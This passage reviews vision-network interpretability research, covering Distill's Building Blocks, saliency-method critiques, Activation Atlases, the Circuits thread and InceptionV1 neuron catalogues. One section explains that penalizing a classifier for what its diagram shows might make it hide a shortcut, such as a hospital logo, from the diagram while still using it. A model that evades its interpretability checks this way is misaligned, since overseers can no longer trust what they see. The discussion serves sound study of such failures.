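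This explanation is much more specific than a heatmap that highlights the dog. Still, "floppy ear" is a person's interpretation of a picture, and the contribution is an estimate from a linear formula. Covering the ear and checking whether the Labrador score falls would be a more direct test.

### Finding groups with matrix factorization

Even one layer has hundreds of channels, many of which are active together. Olah and Satyanarayan grouped them with non-negative matrix factorization. The method starts by writing a layer's activations as a matrix $V$, with a row for each position and a column for each channel. It then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is as close as possible to $V$:

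$$\min_{W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0} \lVert V - WH \rVert^2$$

Each row of $H$ describes a group as a mixture of channels. Each column of $W$ gives the strength of one group at every position. For example, take four positions and three channels, which detect floppy ears, fur and whiskers:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 2 & 6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

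The first group combines ears and fur and is active at the first two positions, where the dog is. The second combines fur and whiskers and is active where the cat is. The method doesn't reduce the number of values in a matrix this small, but for mixed4e, six groups take 6,168 numbers instead of 163,072. Real activations don't factor exactly, so the method loses some detail.

A group is a direction in the layer, so the program can make a picture of it and calculate its contribution to a class. If each unit of ear activation raises the Labrador logit by 2, each unit of whisker activation lowers it by 1, and fur has no effect, the dog group contributes 6 and the cat group −9.

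Because no number can be negative, groups can't cancel each other out. This makes them less efficient at reproducing the activations but, in Olah and Satyanarayan's experience, more independent and easier to interpret. Each set of groups applies to only one photograph.

The researchers could factorize the activations to get groups that describe what the network detected, or the attributions to get groups that describe what caused its answer. They also tried to make the groups in neighbouring layers fit together, but weren't confident that they had found the best way.

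### A grammar of interfaces

Olah and Satyanarayan described all these diagrams with a "grammar". Each element of a diagram has content, such as activations or attributions, and a style of presentation, such as a heatmap or a feature visualization. It also has a substrate, meaning a layer and the units the designer divides it into. Operations such as filtering select what to show.

An ordinary saliency map, for example, shows attributions as a heatmap, with the input's pixels as its substrate. Replacing the pixels with positions in the mixed4d layer gives one of the article's diagrams. The grammar also suggests diagrams that nobody has built. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had estimated which training photographs most influenced a network's answer. The same method could be used to show which photographs most influenced the floppy-ear detectors' response.

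This is useful for finding designs, but not for judging whether a diagram is accurate. Olah and Satyanarayan called their interfaces "speculative" and ended the article with reasons to distrust them.

### How a diagram can mislead

Polysemantic neurons are a problem for a semantic dictionary. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars but its picture shows only a cat, a reader looking at a photograph of a car will think the network detected a cat. The article suggests showing several diverse pictures or using directions that separate the meanings better. More generally, a diagram can mislead readers even if everything in it is correct, perhaps because of what it omits.

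Olah and Satyanarayan also warned that using the diagrams in training rewards a network for looking right in the diagram. Such training would let people give feedback on how a network reaches its decisions as well as on the decisions themselves, which might catch discrimination that is hard to notice in its answers. The methods are differentiable, so training could adjust the weights in response to what a diagram shows.

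Suppose people penalize a medical classifier whenever the diagram shows that it used a hospital's logo to diagnose an X-ray. Training might make the network ignore the logo, or it might spread the logo's influence over hundreds of channels, with too little in each to appear in the diagram. The penalty disappears in both cases, but in the second the classifier still uses the logo and the diagram no longer shows it.

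### Do saliency methods explain the network?

Attribution already had critics. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built two handwritten-digit classifiers that differed only in how they encoded the input. One used pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other used values from −1 to 0. The researchers changed the constants in the second network's first layer to compensate, so its predictions and gradients were identical to the first network's.

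Multiplying the gradient by the input still gave different explanations for the two networks. If the gradient for a pixel is 2 and its value is 0.5, its attribution is 1. In the second network the gradient is the same but the pixel's value is −0.5, so its attribution is −1. The researchers made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation for a digit by adding a carefully chosen constant pattern to every input.

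Integrated gradients adds up gradients on a path from a reference image to the real one. It passed the simpler test when the reference was a black image but failed when the reference was all zeros. Both versions failed the test with the cat image. Neither test affected plain gradients or a method that derives its reference from patterns in the data.

The formula in the Distill diagrams has the same form, with an activation in place of a pixel. Zero is less arbitrary for an activation than for a pixel, because an activation after ReLU is zero when its feature was not detected. So this result is a weaker objection to attribution in hidden layers than to attribution in pixels.

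In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations depend on what a network has learned. (Justin Gilmer had been the acting editor for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which means that he handled the submission in place of Distill's regular editors, who had a conflict of interest.) They replaced a later Inception network's weights with random numbers, block by block from the top down, until nothing it had learned remained. By then, an explanation of the network's decision should have changed completely.

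Plain gradients changed, but Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, gave almost the same picture throughout. Gradient times input was more confusing, because the signs of its values were soon unrelated to the original signs, yet the shape of the bird in the photograph was still visible after several blocks were random.

In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel is zero, so multiplying the picture by random noise gives a speckled digit. This looks like a plausible explanation, although the noise contains no information about the network. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, which doesn't use a network, produced pictures strikingly similar to those of some saliency methods.

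In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorized their training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a digit as if it were evidence. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, a 2023 review, counts only two methods that fully passed both tests.

One of the methods that passed, GradCAM, weights the channels of a late layer by their average gradients. It is somewhat encouraging that the Distill diagrams of positions use a similar calculation, though without the averaging. But they also multiply activations by gradients, so strong activations could remain visible even where the gradients are meaningless. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test the exact method used in the diagrams.

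Some researchers dispute the tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a reply in which they argued that the results depend on the choice of pictures. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified test with several objects in each picture. This makes its original failure less conclusive, but a map that outlines the only object in a photograph is still weak evidence about how the network classified it. Passing doesn't prove much either, since a map can depend on the network's weights and still misstate their effects.

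Olah and Satyanarayan accepted that many attribution methods seemed unreliable. They trusted attribution between adjacent layers more because the relationship there is essentially linear. Before the ReLU, each activation contributes exactly its weight times its value to the next neuron's total. In the earlier example $\mathrm{ReLU}(e + s - 4)$, the ear adds 3 to the total, the snout adds 2, and the constant subtracts 4. The errors come from treating those numbers as contributions to the ReLU's output.

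This argument is good for a single convolution but weaker for neighbouring blocks of InceptionV1, because some branches within a block apply two convolutions with a ReLU between them. For layers further apart, the researchers relied on their experience that attribution from high-level features to the output was more consistent than attribution to the pixels, but they gave no measurements to support this.

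### Activation Atlas

All these diagrams explain one photograph at a time. A year later, in March 2019, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, used the same ingredients to give an overview of a whole layer. They made an activation atlas as follows:

1. Run one million ImageNet training photographs through the network, and record the list of activations at one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
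2. Arrange the million lists on a flat map with UMAP, a program that tries to keep similar lists close together.
3. Draw a grid over the map and average the lists in each cell.
4. Make a feature visualization of each average, and label it with the class that it most supports on average.

For the pictures, they changed the usual objective so that it rewards the right proportions of activations as well as large ones. If $h$ is the list of activations that a picture produces and $v$ is the average it should resemble, the program maximizes

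$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert)^n}$$

where a larger $n$ puts more weight on the proportions. Take $v = (1, 0)$. The usual objective, $h \cdot v$, prefers $h = (3, 3)$, which scores 3, to $h = (2.5, 0)$, which scores 2.5. With $n = 1$, the scores become about 2.1 and 2.5. The second list now wins because it doesn't activate the unwanted neuron.

The mixed4c atlas looks like a map with regions. Animal heads give way to fur, then to legs and feet, then to bare ground, beaches and water. Text, people and fruit have their own regions. The categories develop from layer to layer. The mixed4a atlas has a vague region for mammals, while in mixed4b people and animals are separate. Sand and water are distinct in mixed4c, but by mixed5b they can appear together as a single sandbar.

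The researchers could also show only the activations that support one class. In mixed4d, the evidence for "fireboat" includes windows, cranes and water. The windows alone support "streetcar" even more strongly, so the network has to combine them with other evidence. In a shorter Google post with the same title, Carter (2019) describes the atlas for "ibex", a wild goat. It contains horns and brown fur but also rocky hillsides, so the network apparently uses the setting as well as the animal.

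### Baseballs, noodles and air tanks

To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues arranged activations by which class they supported more. Some of the evidence was surprising. A baseball-like pattern supported "great white shark" over "grey whale", apparently because one detector responded both to red stitching and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth. A round, metallic pattern supported "scuba diver" over "snorkel". It was most strongly associated with "steam locomotive", so the network was probably using locomotive features to detect air tanks. Noodles supported "wok" over "frying pan".

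The researchers tested predictions based on these observations. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's classification changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the classification became "baseball".

They then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two out of five photographs. Choosing the most effective size and the best of the four corners raised this to about half. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the objects weren't working merely by covering part of the photograph.

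OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* gives a success rate of 45% for the noodle patch and up to 93% for some others. The most successful patches used detectors that respond to two different things, as the baseball patch did. The noodle patch worked instead because noodles often appear with woks in photographs, even though they don't make a pan a wok. OpenAI considered this failure more interesting because bias in a classifier can arise in the same way.

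This is better evidence than a convincing diagram, since the predictions could have failed. But the researchers chose the comparisons by hand, tested one network, and warned that many comparisons reveal no effective patch. Patches that a computer optimizes to fool a network work far more reliably. Noise is also a fairly weak control, and patches of objects chosen without the atlas would have shown more clearly how much the atlas helped.

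Averaging can hide differences between the activations in a cell of the atlas, and changing the grid size or the UMAP settings can change the map. In early layers the class labels are fairly arbitrary, because a texture without its context is weak evidence of the class. Carter and colleagues also found it hard to learn anything by comparing atlases of two slightly different networks, so the method was of little use for the model diffing that the Clarity team wanted. An atlas shows which combinations of neurons are common, but not how the neurons combine or which connections produce those combinations.

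## The claims and publication format of the Circuits project

Researchers have to read the weights between neurons to find out how the neurons combine, which is slow work even in a network as small as InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, the essay that opened the Circuits thread in March 2020, Olah and colleagues argued that single neurons, and even single weights, deserve serious study, and that it was worth spending thousands of hours tracing the connections in one network.

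The Circuits project modeled its approach on the use of microscopes in biology. Once biologists could see cells, they had a new kind of object to study, and cell biology became more than careful zoology. Microscopes had received little attention for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one, including the first picture of a cell.

The comparison is weak evidence, since people remember the instruments that worked. The practical argument is better. Reliable statements about a whole network are very hard to make, but a handful of neurons and their weights is small enough to check. However, a statement about so few neurons covers very little of what the network does. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about the whole network down into statements about small parts.

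### Three speculative claims

The essay rests on three claims:

1. **Features.** "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions."
2. **Circuits.** Weights connect features to form circuits.
3. **Universality.** "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

The first two come with a rider, that people can rigorously study and understand the features and circuits in question.

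Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative and compared them with three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann held that the cell is the basic unit of living things, and that each cell is both a separate entity and a building block of the organism. Both ideas survive in modern biology. His third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues concluded that a strong claim can be worth stating even if it may turn out to be false.

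"Zoom In" also presents the claims partly as advice about how to study networks. This makes them harder to refute, because an experiment can more easily disprove a description than show that a way of working is a bad idea.

### Are features the basic units?

The claim about features would be in doubt if most neurons and directions did not respond to anything a person could describe, or if the network's outputs depended mainly on those that nobody can interpret.

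Olah and colleagues offered three examples in its favour. They chose curve detectors because these fall between edge detectors, which are widely accepted, and detectors for things like ears and faces, which many researchers doubt. Seven kinds of evidence, covered in a later section, support the curve detectors. The team had not expected to find high-low frequency detectors, the texture-boundary neurons that Schubert analysed, so these help to answer the suspicion that researchers find only what they expect. The last example is a neuron that responds to dogs' heads at any angle. The evidence for it is mostly an optimized picture and some photographs.

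Three well-chosen examples can show that meaningful features exist, but they can't establish the team's belief that the typical neuron is meaningful. Testing that belief would require picking neurons at random and counting how many are meaningful. The team's estimate of how many neurons it understood doesn't settle the question either, since the rest might be meaningful but unexamined, or might not be meaningful.

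Polysemantic neurons such as 4e:55 are evidence against treating the neuron as the basic unit, but the project's claim is that features correspond to directions. This makes the claim harder to refute and also harder to test, because when a neuron makes no sense, the real feature may lie in a direction that nobody has tried. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers might one day "unfold" a network, turning each polysemantic neuron into several pure features, but they had no method for doing so.

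Sparse autoencoders later provided a way to learn a set of directions from the activations. Bozoukov's 2025 workshop paper, *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, reports that earlier researchers had used them to extract interpretable features from InceptionV1's early layers. This supports the decision to define features as directions, but it doesn't establish how much of the network such features account for.

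### Do the weights form readable circuits?

Olah and colleagues had expected a mess, but they reported that the weights between neurons had an orderly structure, often with symmetries, when they knew what the neurons at both ends detected. Weights that still looked arbitrary would have counted against the claim about circuits. The three examples were the circuits for curves, for dogs' heads facing left and right, and for cars.

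They also proposed a sharper test: someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. For example, a car detector might have the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(2w + 2v - 3)$, where $w$ and $v$ are the activations of a wheel detector and a window detector. If both are 1, the car detector's activation is 1. Changing the wheel weight from 2 to 0 makes the input to the ReLU −1, so the activation drops to 0.

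Olah and colleagues pointed out that, for a small enough circuit, such predictions become a matter of mathematics. That mathematics can't be wrong, and it would come out the same even if the "wheel detector" responded to any dark circle. An experiment can refute the label, though, for instance by finding that a photograph of a window above two black dinner plates activates the car detector just as strongly as a car does. The claim about circuits is therefore falsifiable, but mostly through the claim about features.

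The team had not yet done much of this testing. For curves, it had set all of a detector's weights by hand and reproduced much of the original's behaviour. For dogs' heads, it planned to edit the weights for a future article, which never appeared in the thread. The essay also mentions many small weights whose role no one understood. Its diagrams combine pairs of layers and leave out the ReLU between them.

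Later work on language models still looked for circuits but mostly stopped reading them directly from the weights between neurons. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper, trains a more interpretable "replacement model" to approximate part of the original model, then traces the computation in the replacement. The resulting circuits are reliable only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

### Do the same features form in other networks?

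Olah and colleagues were most cautious about universality and described their evidence as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several networks with different designs, including AlexNet and ResNet. They had also seen a couple of such low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

Other researchers had already found that neurons in different networks can be highly correlated. Correlation doesn't show that the neurons detect the same feature, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would also be highly correlated. For proof, Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to characterize several features carefully and show that those features, not just correlated ones, form in many networks. Researchers would then have to show that the same pattern of weights connects the features in each network.

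In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) found these detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. They also factorized the weights leading into the detectors in three networks besides InceptionV1. In each, the detectors combined a group of neurons that responds to fine texture with one that responds to coarse texture.

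This is real evidence, since networks with different designs need not have shared the same construction. But it concerns one early feature in networks that all learned from photographs, and agreement is least surprising in early features. Researchers had long accepted that the first layer of such networks learns much the same edge-like filters. A floppy-ear detector with the same circuit in four networks would have been stronger evidence. A more demanding test would be to predict a feature from artificial networks and then find it in animals' brains, and some neuroscientists suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

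The project could survive without universality, but it would have to change. If the claim holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it for every new network. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important networks and hope that those stop changing every year, and the thousands of hours spent studying an ageing image classifier would have taught people mainly about that classifier.

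### The dispute over qualitative evidence

Interpretability had no agreed way of judging results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks, and others wanted user studies like those the Tübingen group ran later that year. Both mainly measure whether a method is useful. Olah and colleagues instead wanted to borrow from natural science, studying a network as a biologist studies an organism and making falsifiable claims about it. They noticed that some of their peers worried the field was too qualitative to count as science, and replied that the discovery of cells had been qualitative too.

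Hubinger, who had already written about Olah's wish to make machine learning more like a natural science, welcomed the essay because it made specific, testable claims on which people might build a field. He argued that if networks really contain meaningful circuits, finding a new one is legitimate science, especially if the same circuits appear in many networks.

Readers of his post were less sure that this would help with safety. One worried that researchers would learn to give convincing explanations of 95% of the weights while missing something dangerous in the other 5%. Someone suggested in reply that researchers rebuild the network from only the parts that people understand and measure how much worse it performs. If it performs much worse, the explanation has missed something important. This would be a good test of the whole approach, and much harder to pass than explaining a single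 circuit.

The fullest objection came in October 2020 from Leavitt and Morcos, two researchers at Facebook. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, they argued that the field relied too much on intuition, striking pictures and selected examples. A vivid picture can make people feel they understand something whether or not the picture is accurate, and researchers who inspect pictures by eye tend to find what they already believe.

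Their warning about intuition starts from the bell curve. In one dimension, most of its mass lies near the centre, but in 10,000 dimensions practically none does. If a point's 10,000 coordinates are drawn independently from a standard bell curve, its squared distance from the centre averages 10,000, so it almost always lies about 100 units away.

They add an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron responds to pictures of random noise. These pictures look like television static, but optimization may produce a plain grey square, because grey is the single most likely value for every pixel. The square does maximize the neuron's activation, but it is a very poor description of the pictures the neuron responds to.

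Leavitt and Morcos then showed how to turn a vague idea into something that an experiment could refute:

| Strength | Hypothesis | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Networks are founded on neurons that respond to particular features | "Founded on" is too vague to test |
| Weak | If such neurons matter, they should exist | Existing is not the same as mattering |
| Average | Removing them should lower the network's accuracy | Tests a cause, but not against a rival explanation |
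| Strong | Removing curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If directions matter more, removing those should do more damage | Either prediction could fail |

The weakest version is uncomfortably close to the first claim in *Zoom In*, since "fundamental unit" is no easier to test than "foundation". But Leavitt and Morcos also list Olah's 2020 work among methods whose claims rest solely on visualization or other qualitative properties, which is unfair to the work on curve detectors, because the evidence there included drawn curves at controlled angles and a set of weights written by hand.

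They also cited experiments as evidence against studying neurons one at a time. Morcos and others found that neurons that respond selectively to one class of picture are no more important to a network's accuracy than confusing ones, and perhaps less. Leavitt and Morcos later trained networks with a penalty on this selectivity, and the networks did about as well or better. These results are strong, but they concern selectivity for classes, and most of the features in *Zoom In* aren't classes. A curve detector that responds to wheels, bowls and snail shells has low class selectivity even though it detects only one thing.

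The proposed test has a gap too, because removing a neuron that does detect curves may barely affect the network's accuracy if the network has several similar curve detectors. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge that removing neurons from a trained network can't settle every question about what those neurons do.

Olah returned to the subject in March 2024 in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, written with Jermyn. They argue that numbers can mislead a young field at least as badly as pictures can. Their standard example is Anscombe's quartet, four datasets that look different when plotted but share the same mean, standard deviation and correlation. A researcher can measure something precisely without knowing whether it tracks the property of interest. They admit to making this mistake themselves, when a change to a training method looked promising in the summary statistics until someone inspected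 the features.

Olah and Jermyn propose the "signal of structure" as an alternative to statistical significance. They argue that some patterns are too complex to be noise, and that if such a pattern can't have come from the measuring instrument or another source, it must reflect something in the object being studied. Examples include Hooke's cells and the weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors. They maintain that such a pattern remains convincing even if the researcher picked it out of hundreds of dull ones. They exclude certain saliency maps because the structure in those maps comes mostly from the photograph.

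That is a good answer to the charge of selecting examples, as long as the claim is only that structure exists. It doesn't establish what the structure means, and Olah and Jermyn concede that people could argue over how to interpret the curve weights. Selected examples also can't show how common something is, so one beautiful circuit is evidence that a network can contain such circuits but not that "the typical neuron is understandable".

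The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition indispensable as a starting point, and Olah and Jermyn say it is exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative work. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that research on mechanisms meets Leavitt and Morcos's standard somewhat better than other interpretability work does, with hypotheses that range from weakly to moderately falsifiable. It also finds that the field still lacks stable units to intervene on and clear criteria for success.

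### A thread in place of a paper

One small family of neurons is an odd subject for a machine learning paper, so Distill invented a format for such studies, the thread, which the editors described as a cross between a Twitter thread, an academic workshop and a book of collected essays. Articles would be shorter and at an earlier stage than a normal Distill paper, with critical comments by experts in neighbouring fields between them. Anyone could join the discussion in an open Slack channel and propose an article or ask for a small project. Authors already in the thread would decide what to include, and an uninvolved editor would step in if they disagreed.

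The editors thought that threads might turn out to be great or terrible. They planned to try two and then reconsider.

The Circuits thread consists of nine articles published over thirteen months. The first was *Zoom In*. The others were a survey of the early layers, two articles on families of neurons, one on how curve detectors are built, one on ways of visualizing weights, and three on patterns that extend across many neurons. Some promised work is missing. The index describes the article on curve detectors as the first of three about them, but lists only one other plainly on the subject.

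The larger gap is in the comments. The index still tells readers to expect critical comments from experts, and it lists none.

By Olah's count in 2020, the channel had more than 300 members, about 20 of them active, and about ten researchers from several institutions were working on circuits. But only three people besides those who wrote *Zoom In* are credited in the thread. The clearest outside contributors among them are Egan and Lim, who wrote the code notebook that let users of PyTorch, a popular software library, apply the methods in Voss, Cammarata and colleagues' *Visualizing Weights* (2021).

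Other outsiders read drafts. *Zoom In* promised future articles by one of them, Stefan Sietzen, but he appears later only in the acknowledgements, among people thanked for their remarks. The authors therefore received outside criticism that readers of the thread never saw. The rule on inclusion gave the Clarity team the first say over what joined the thread, though nothing suggests that the team turned anyone away.

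Distill began the second trial of the format in August 2020 with *Thread* (2020), on self-organizing systems. In these systems, simple units each follow a local rule and together grow a picture or recognize a handwritten digit. The thread used the same rules as Circuits, and its index lists no expert comments either. When Distill went on hiatus in July 2021, the editors allowed both threads to continue but did not evaluate the format.

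### A discussion that did attract comments

A year before the threads, Distill had published this kind of criticism. In May 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT released a paper on adversarial examples. They slightly altered photographs until a network misclassified them, for example labelling a dog "cat", and then trained a new network only on the altered photographs and their wrong labels. The new network could still classify ordinary photographs. The researchers concluded that photographs contain patterns that people can't see but that help predict the right class. This also bears on *Zoom In*, because a network that relies on such patterns has useful features that nobody could put into words.

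Huszár had suggested that Distill publish discussions of other people's papers, and Olah and Schubert organized one. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) contains six comments, each with a reply from the original researchers. Some commenters spent weeks on new experiments. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who both began as sceptics, independently reproduced the original paper's main result. Nakkiran also constructed adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing useful, which suggests that some are simply bugs.

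In response to the exchange, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they never meant to deny that adversarial examples can be bugs, and promise to revise their paper to make this clear.

The group was not entirely independent of the journal, since Goh wrote two of the six comments and worked with both organizers on the Clarity team. Distill's editors were still impressed, and in 2021 the journal reported that reviewers put in far more effort when they think a paper matters and expect their review to count as a scientific contribution.

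The threads offered commenters the same credit, so credit alone can't explain the difference. The 2019 discussion covered one paper that people were already debating, and its organizers approached particular researchers and published all the responses together. A thread had no closing date, and its early articles described neurons that few people outside the channel had examined.

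## Cataloguing the neurons of a network

To examine a neuron and criticize claims about it, outsiders need the network, the code that makes pictures of its neurons, and a shared label for each neuron. The group had already released its code as Lucid, and OpenAI put pictures of every neuron in several networks on a website. The Clarity team then sorted the first 1,056 neurons of InceptionV1 into families.

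### Lucid and its notebooks

Lucid splits the 2017 visualization recipe into separate parts for defining the objective, storing the picture as frequencies, shifting and rotating it, and running the optimization. The library also includes pretrained networks, so a user can load InceptionV1, name a layer and a channel, and get a picture with a few lines of code.

The team published example notebooks, documents that mix explanations with code the reader can run. They opened in a browser and ran on Google's servers, with no setup and a free graphics processor. One visualizes combinations of neurons, and another rebuilds the diagrams of grouped activations from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. A reader who doubted a published picture could make it again with other settings, which was useful because a single run can add misleading details, such as the eyes in the picture of the fur detector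 4a:143.

Instead of Lucid, later researchers have often used Lucent, a version that Swee Kiat Lim wrote for PyTorch. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) found that Lucent's copy of the network behaved significantly differently from the original, because the conversion had slightly changed a step that scales activations according to the activity of neighbouring channels. Gorton published a correction. Before that, someone using Lucent to check a claim from the Circuits thread could have got a different answer merely because the network was different.

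### OpenAI Microscope

In April 2020, OpenAI launched Microscope, a website with pictures of every significant layer and neuron in a small set of vision networks. OpenAI's announcement gives the number as eight in one place and nine in another. The networks included AlexNet, InceptionV1 and ResNet v2, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models*. The Next Web (2020) also mentions a version of AlexNet labelled "Places". OpenAI planned to add more networks. Researchers later used Microscope to study CLIP, a newer OpenAI model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*.

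Users chose a "location" (a part of a network) and a "technique" (a way of looking at it). InfoQ (2020) lists three kinds of display: feature visualizations, photographs that strongly activated the neuron, and plots of its response to families of artificial images. These plots can show, for instance, how a neuron's activation changes as a drawn line rotates.

Making all these pictures takes hundreds of hours on graphics processors. Preparing them in advance cut the time to look up a neuron from minutes to seconds, and OpenAI credits this speed with helping the team discover high-low frequency detectors. That is plausible, because people browse more when each lookup is quick, and nobody would have thought to search for such an odd feature.

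Every neuron also had its own web link. OpenAI gives the example of a claim that 4c:447 detects cars by combining a wheel detector, 4b:373, with a window detector, 4b:237. A sceptic could open all three links and check whether, for example, the supposed wheel detector also responds to plates. The links also identified the version of InceptionV1, which was necessary because at least five were in circulation.

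OpenAI called the networks "model organisms", after the few species that biologists study in great detail. It wanted many researchers to be able to compare results on the same networks for years, which they couldn't do if everyone moved to the newest classifier. Biologists concentrate on fruit flies and mice partly because much of what they learn applies to other animals. Whether findings about one network apply to others depends on the claim of universality, which the team considered the most speculative of its three claims. A shared network lets researchers check each other's work even if universality is false.

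OpenAI's announcement still linked to Microscope in August 2026, though that doesn't show that the site works. Other people have built replacements for Microscope that cover InceptionV1. One unofficial microscope, with pages such as *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, shows an optimized picture for each neuron and the ten ImageNet photographs that activate it most. Youngjin Shin's playground covers more than 1,500 units and offers several of the objectives from the 2017 article.

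### Sorting the first 1,056 neurons

In 2017, the appendix to *Feature Visualization* showed what InceptionV1's channels respond to, layer by layer, with captions such as "Billiard balls" and "Dogs on leash". *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, the second article in the Circuits thread, went further in April 2020 by covering every neuron in the first five layers. These layers are the easiest to study because they have relatively few neurons and are only a few steps of computation from the pixels.

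The team looked at each neuron's feature visualization and dataset examples, how the previous layer produced it, and how the next layer used it. It then grouped neurons that seemed to detect similar things, such as the same pattern in a dozen orientations or colours, and put the rest in a miscellaneous group. The team compared this to the story that Dmitri Mendeleev found the periodic table by arranging cards that listed the elements' properties. Some historians doubt the story, but scientists have often found it useful to sort things before they could explain them.

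| Layer | Neurons | Main families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Edge-like Gabor filters and colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Complex Gabor filters, colour contrast, coarse patterns |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines, tiny curves, corners, textures, colour contrast |
| mixed3a | 256 | Curves, small circles and eyes, triangles, high-low frequency, black and white |
| mixed3b | 480 | Boundaries, circles, spirals, fur, early head detectors |

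According to the newsletter *Dynamically Typed*, the two families in the first layer make up 85% of that layer's neurons. Line detectors make up about a quarter of conv2d2. The later layer mixed3b has more than a dozen families, many of them hard to describe in a word or two. The early families are large and familiar from other vision networks, so most of the new information is in the later layers, where the sorting into families is also less certain.

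The black and white family in mixed3a has an especially simple circuit. Almost all of its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors. Suppose a neuron's activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2r - 2g)$, where $r$ and $g$ are the activations of detectors for red and green. The activation is 1 when neither colour is present and falls to 0 when either detector reaches 0.5. Neurons in this family therefore detect the absence of colour, which can help the network recognize old photographs.

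### From edges to boundaries

A Gabor filter responds to a short edge or stripe with a particular orientation and position. In InceptionV1, as in other networks, these filters usually come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. The edge detector with weights of −1, 0 and +1 gives a total of −3 for an edge whose bright side is on the left. ReLU turns that total into 0, so only the detector's partner responds to the edge.

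In conv2d1, complex Gabor filters add such partners together. If $z$ is the total before the ReLU, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = |z|$$

which is 3 for both kinds of edge. The new neuron still responds to the orientation of the edge but no longer depends on which side is bright. It also combines filters that respond to slightly different positions, so the exact place of the edge matters less. Neuroscientists had long known of cells in animals' brains that behave like this.

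The windows in conv2d2 are 3 positions wide, so its neurons can combine edges in different places. A row of edges with the same orientation makes a line, and edges that turn a little at each step make a tiny curve. The individual edges are visible in the feature visualizations. The line and curve detectors are still imprecise. For example, a line detector responds somewhat to a small curve that touches its line.

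Mixed3a detects larger curves, and combines early curve and circle detectors into detectors for small circles and eyes. In mixed3b, curve detectors contribute to detectors for spirals, S-shapes and more complete circles. This layer also has boundary detectors, which respond to several signs that one object ends and another begins, although they look at first like ordinary edge or curve detectors. A brown dog against brown grass may have almost no edge in brightness, but its fur is sharp and the grass is blurred. High-low frequency detectors from mixed3a respond to that difference. The boundary detector mostly ignores which side is sharp, just as a complex Gabor filter ignores which side is bright.

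This sequence makes the catalogue more convincing than a list of captions. If a neuron labelled "curve" had nothing to do with curves, its connections to edge detectors and circle detectors probably wouldn't make sense. But the same people looked at the connections and chose the labels, so the two kinds of evidence aren't fully independent.

### Where one family ends and another begins

The team described its families of neurons as ad hoc. It suspected that some were real groups, used others mainly for convenience, and had low confidence in some. The survey began as Olah's project to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron. He drafted the text, drawing on what the whole team had learned. A few neurons later got entire articles, but many got only a few minutes of attention. The survey includes no test of whether a second person sorting the same neurons independently would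 form the same families.

Even how to name a family is open to dispute. Mixed3a has neurons that respond to triangles, but the next layer often uses them just as detectors of several edges, or as one of many signs of a convex boundary. Sorting neurons by what activates them would put these with shapes, while sorting by use might put them with boundary cues. The fur families raise a different problem, since they probably reflect the many dogs in ImageNet and may be missing from a network trained on other photographs.

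The unexplained neurons are also hard to count. Olah's estimate of 80% coverage in the early layers would leave about 200 of these 1,056 neurons unexplained, if it applied evenly to all five layers. But placing a neuron in a family doesn't necessarily mean that anyone understands it well. Mixed3b was particularly frustrating because some of its neurons seem to be a step towards detecting parts of animals but still respond to many other things.

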